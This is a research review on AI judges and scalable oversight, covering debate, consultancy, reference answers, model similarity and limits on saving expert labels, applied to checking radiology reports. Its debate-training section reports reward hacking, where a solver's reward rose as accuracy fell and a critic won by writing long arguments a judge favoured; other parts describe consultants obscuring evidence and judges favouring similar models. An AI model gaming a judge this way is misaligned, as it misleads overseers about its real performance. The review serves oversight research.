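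In some models, skill at spotting flaws also did not match skill at explaining them. On graduate-level science problems, GPT-4o spotted flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at explaining the flaw. Comparing only their verdicts would have missed this difference. Models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for a wrong reason. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these, and human programmers found it in 26%.

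These tests provide little evidence about omissions. In surgery and law, experts labelled each sentence as correct or flawed, so they had no way to mark a fact missing from the whole answer. They also didn't grade errors by how much harm they would do. To find an omission in a radiology report, a critic would need its own list of what the image shows, which is how RadRef works.

### Debate before a weaker judge

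In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, human or AI, picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many experiments, the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time.

A doctor with one AI draft is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws this parallel for AI advice in general. It cites experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which is close to omitting it.

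Debate has worked best against this problem. In several experiments, debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see and quote passages the other side had left out. When judges could see everything themselves, debate's advantage shrank. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains over consultancy on mathematics, coding and logic tasks. An opponent that had seen the 75-year-old patient's X-ray could tell the judge that candidate B reports no pneumothorax when one is visible. But a claim about an image is harder to prove than a quotation, and a judge that can't read X-rays would have to decide which debater to believe.

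Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic's argument helps a judge that can see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
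| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked the solution much less often when they had a critique, and tended to summarise it instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before adding a critic, a hospital could measure whether it is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge still does its own checking. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one critique would be enough.

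People may benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A consultancy left accuracy about the same.

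AI judges had mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The weakest judges may need a less adversarial format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges about 3% worse.

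In all these experiments, the judge chose between answers or ruled a solution right or wrong. None tested whether a judge can tell a dangerous error from a trivial one. A debate about severity would need an opponent that argued over consequences ("this patient needs a chest drain now") and experts to grade the errors beforehand.

### Debate as a training method

Debate might also make a judge's score safer to train on. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the team had them and could check directly for reward hacking.

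With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver kept its gains for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with training on the correct answers.

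This only worked when the critic wrote briefly. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. GREEN's tendency to reward repeated sentences had a similar effect on report generators. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning this way, but they also kept it from explaining complicated points. That could be a serious restriction for a CT report that should cover a dozen findings but omits some of them. The mathematics problems don't test this, because the judge only had to decide whether one final answer was correct.

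### When the judge doesn't know the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a correct reference answer helps a judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, each with a full answer. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, whose answers GPT-4 had written, and corrected the 15 answers that were wrong or badly reasoned.

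Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses, and the team dropped the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges, marking each response correct or incorrect under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the human answer as the reference.

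The table splits the results by whether the judge answered the question correctly itself. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judge | Knew the answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Didn't know: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
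| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Judges that didn't know the answer were little better than chance without a human reference. Given a reference, they agreed with the annotators fairly well, and the small Qwen model did better than GPT-4o without one. This may help explain why newer language models were barely better than older ones inside RadMatch, which always has a reference. Kappa depends on the share of responses that are correct, so the left and right halves of the table aren't strictly comparable.

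These judges date from 2024. Current models could answer more of the questions themselves, so they should also judge answers to them better. That wouldn't help with questions that current models get wrong, which are where scalable oversight matters most.

A reference answer helps judges only if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. Kappa fell to 0.21 with a reference that the team had edited to be wrong, mostly because judges rejected correct responses. A radiologist's report that omits a real finding is also a partly wrong reference.

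The annotators marked a whole response wrong if any part of it was wrong, so the study can't show whether a reference helps a judge assess how serious an error is. The study also didn't count omissions separately.

### Agreement with experts in other fields

Krumdick and colleagues cite a study of dietetics and mental health by Szymanski and colleagues (2025), who compared GPT-4's ratings with those of professionals. Agreement was only moderate, and the study had just 25 questions.

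In law, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave an AI judge the official answers to legal questions and asked it to mark GPT-4o's responses. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the responses, rejected 10.8% that the raters accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. It was stricter than the raters about missing detail, rejecting some answers that were accurate but not specific enough. These percentages give a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two raters. The raters wrote the paper and worked from the official answers, so the comparison isn't with independent legal experts.

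Two studies compared AI judges' marks on professional legal exams with those of real examiners. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model came reasonably close to the examiners' marks on three exam papers but tended to mark essays higher. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that automatic marks on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from the examining committee's.

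*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) comes closest to testing for omissions, because it has a separate label for answers that are broadly right but lack key details. One person labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and language models that were given the correct answers did the same.

| Judge | Agreement, strict | Agreement if "incomplete" can pass for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.7% | 83.9% |
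| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 84.4% |

The two judges look equally good by the looser standard. Claude was well ahead by the strict one, but about half of its disagreements with the annotator seem to have been over whether an answer was complete. With only one annotator, there is no way to know how often two people would have disagreed about completeness. The label also doesn't record how important the missing detail was.

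### Models that make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer and tested whether this affects judging.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

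Suppose a report generator and a checker answer the same yes/no questions about findings on X-rays, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 12% of the questions instead of 4%, and the checker misses 60% of the generator's mistakes instead of 20%. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

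Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate accuracy and similarity. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

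All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation averaged 0.84, but much of that arises because accurate models resemble one another. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Buying the checker from a different company than the report-writing model may therefore protect a hospital less than it expects.

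Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, but no arrangement significantly improved accuracy. In panels of similar judges, those who started in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in mixed panels.

Differences between models also help in training. A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. A judge trained on another model's labels, as GREEN was on GPT-4's, may therefore improve most when those labels contain information that it lacks.

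All this evidence comes from tasks with fixed answers. Researchers could apply the same measure to questions about X-rays. Missed findings would appear as wrong "no" answers, and questions about size or urgency could reveal errors about severity.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Even an unreliable judge could save radiologists time if it let them mark fewer reports. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on that saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a generator's drafts contain a significant error. The judge reads a very large number of drafts, and radiologists mark a random sample of them. The judge's estimate of that share may be far off, but the sample shows by how much, so the developer can correct it.

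The proof shows that the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, under these conditions:

- The experts and the judge each give every draft a pass or a fail.
- The experts' sample is random, and the corrected estimate must be right on average however biased the judge is.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half the drafts, but on no larger a share than the share of drafts that pass.

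The last condition describes a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates. If 90% of drafts pass and the judge is right about at most 90% of them, it makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad drafts. Its flags then can't follow the bad drafts closely. With ρ as the Pearson correlation between the two sets of verdicts,

labels needed with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

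and Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half under these conditions. They also prove that no other method of correction that meets the conditions can do better.

If 100 of 1,000 drafts are bad, and a judge flags all 100 along with 100 good ones, it agrees with the radiologists on 90% of drafts. The covariance between "bad" and "flagged" is 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.08, and the variances are 0.09 and 0.16. The squared correlation, ρ², is therefore 0.08²/(0.09 × 0.16), or 0.44. Estimating the error rate to within about three percentage points would take 400 labels without a judge and 222 with this one.

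The best correction for this judge is

estimate = share bad in the sample + ½ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose radiologists find errors in 12% of a sample of drafts, and the judge flags 23% of that sample but 20% of all drafts. The sample is probably a little worse than average, so the estimated error rate for all drafts is 12% minus half of the 3-point difference, or 10.5%. The factor of one half reflects how far the judge's flags can be trusted. Subtracting the full difference would add so much noise that using the judge would not reduce the number of radiologist labels needed.

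The table applies the formula to other judges. Lu and colleagues measured the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on ReEvalMed, and the other rates are invented. In all the rows, 10% of drafts are assumed to be bad.

| Judge | Bad drafts flagged, of 100 | Good drafts flagged, of 900 | Agreement with radiologists | Labels needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% | 400 |
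| GPT-5.1, two passes | 95 | 275 | 72% | 336 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one pass | 91.5 | 144 | 85% | 286 |
| Flags all the bad drafts and as many good ones | 100 | 100 | 90% | 222 |
| A much more accurate judge | 95 | 10 | 98.5% | 62 |

A judge that passes everything agrees with the radiologists 90% of the time but saves no labels, so a high agreement rate is not evidence that a judge saves any. The limit doesn't apply to the last judge because it is right more often than the generator. That is plausible where checking is much easier than writing, as it may be for a judge with a good reference report. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could cut the number of labels needed to a quarter at best.

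In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that AI judges usually reduced the number of labels needed by less than half. The main exceptions were leading models judging much weaker ones.

Skipping the correction can put models in the wrong order. Suppose several generators are right wherever the judge is right, and also in some cases where the judge is wrong. The judge then marks each extra correct answer as a mistake, so the best generator gets the lowest score.

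The limit applies to estimating an average, so a judge that saves few labels could still be useful for choosing which drafts a radiologist should reread. The limit is strictest for the rarest errors. If 1% of drafts missed an emergency, radiologists would have to label about 1,500 drafts to measure that rate to within half a percentage point. A judge would have to assess more than 99% of drafts correctly to save them more than half of that work.
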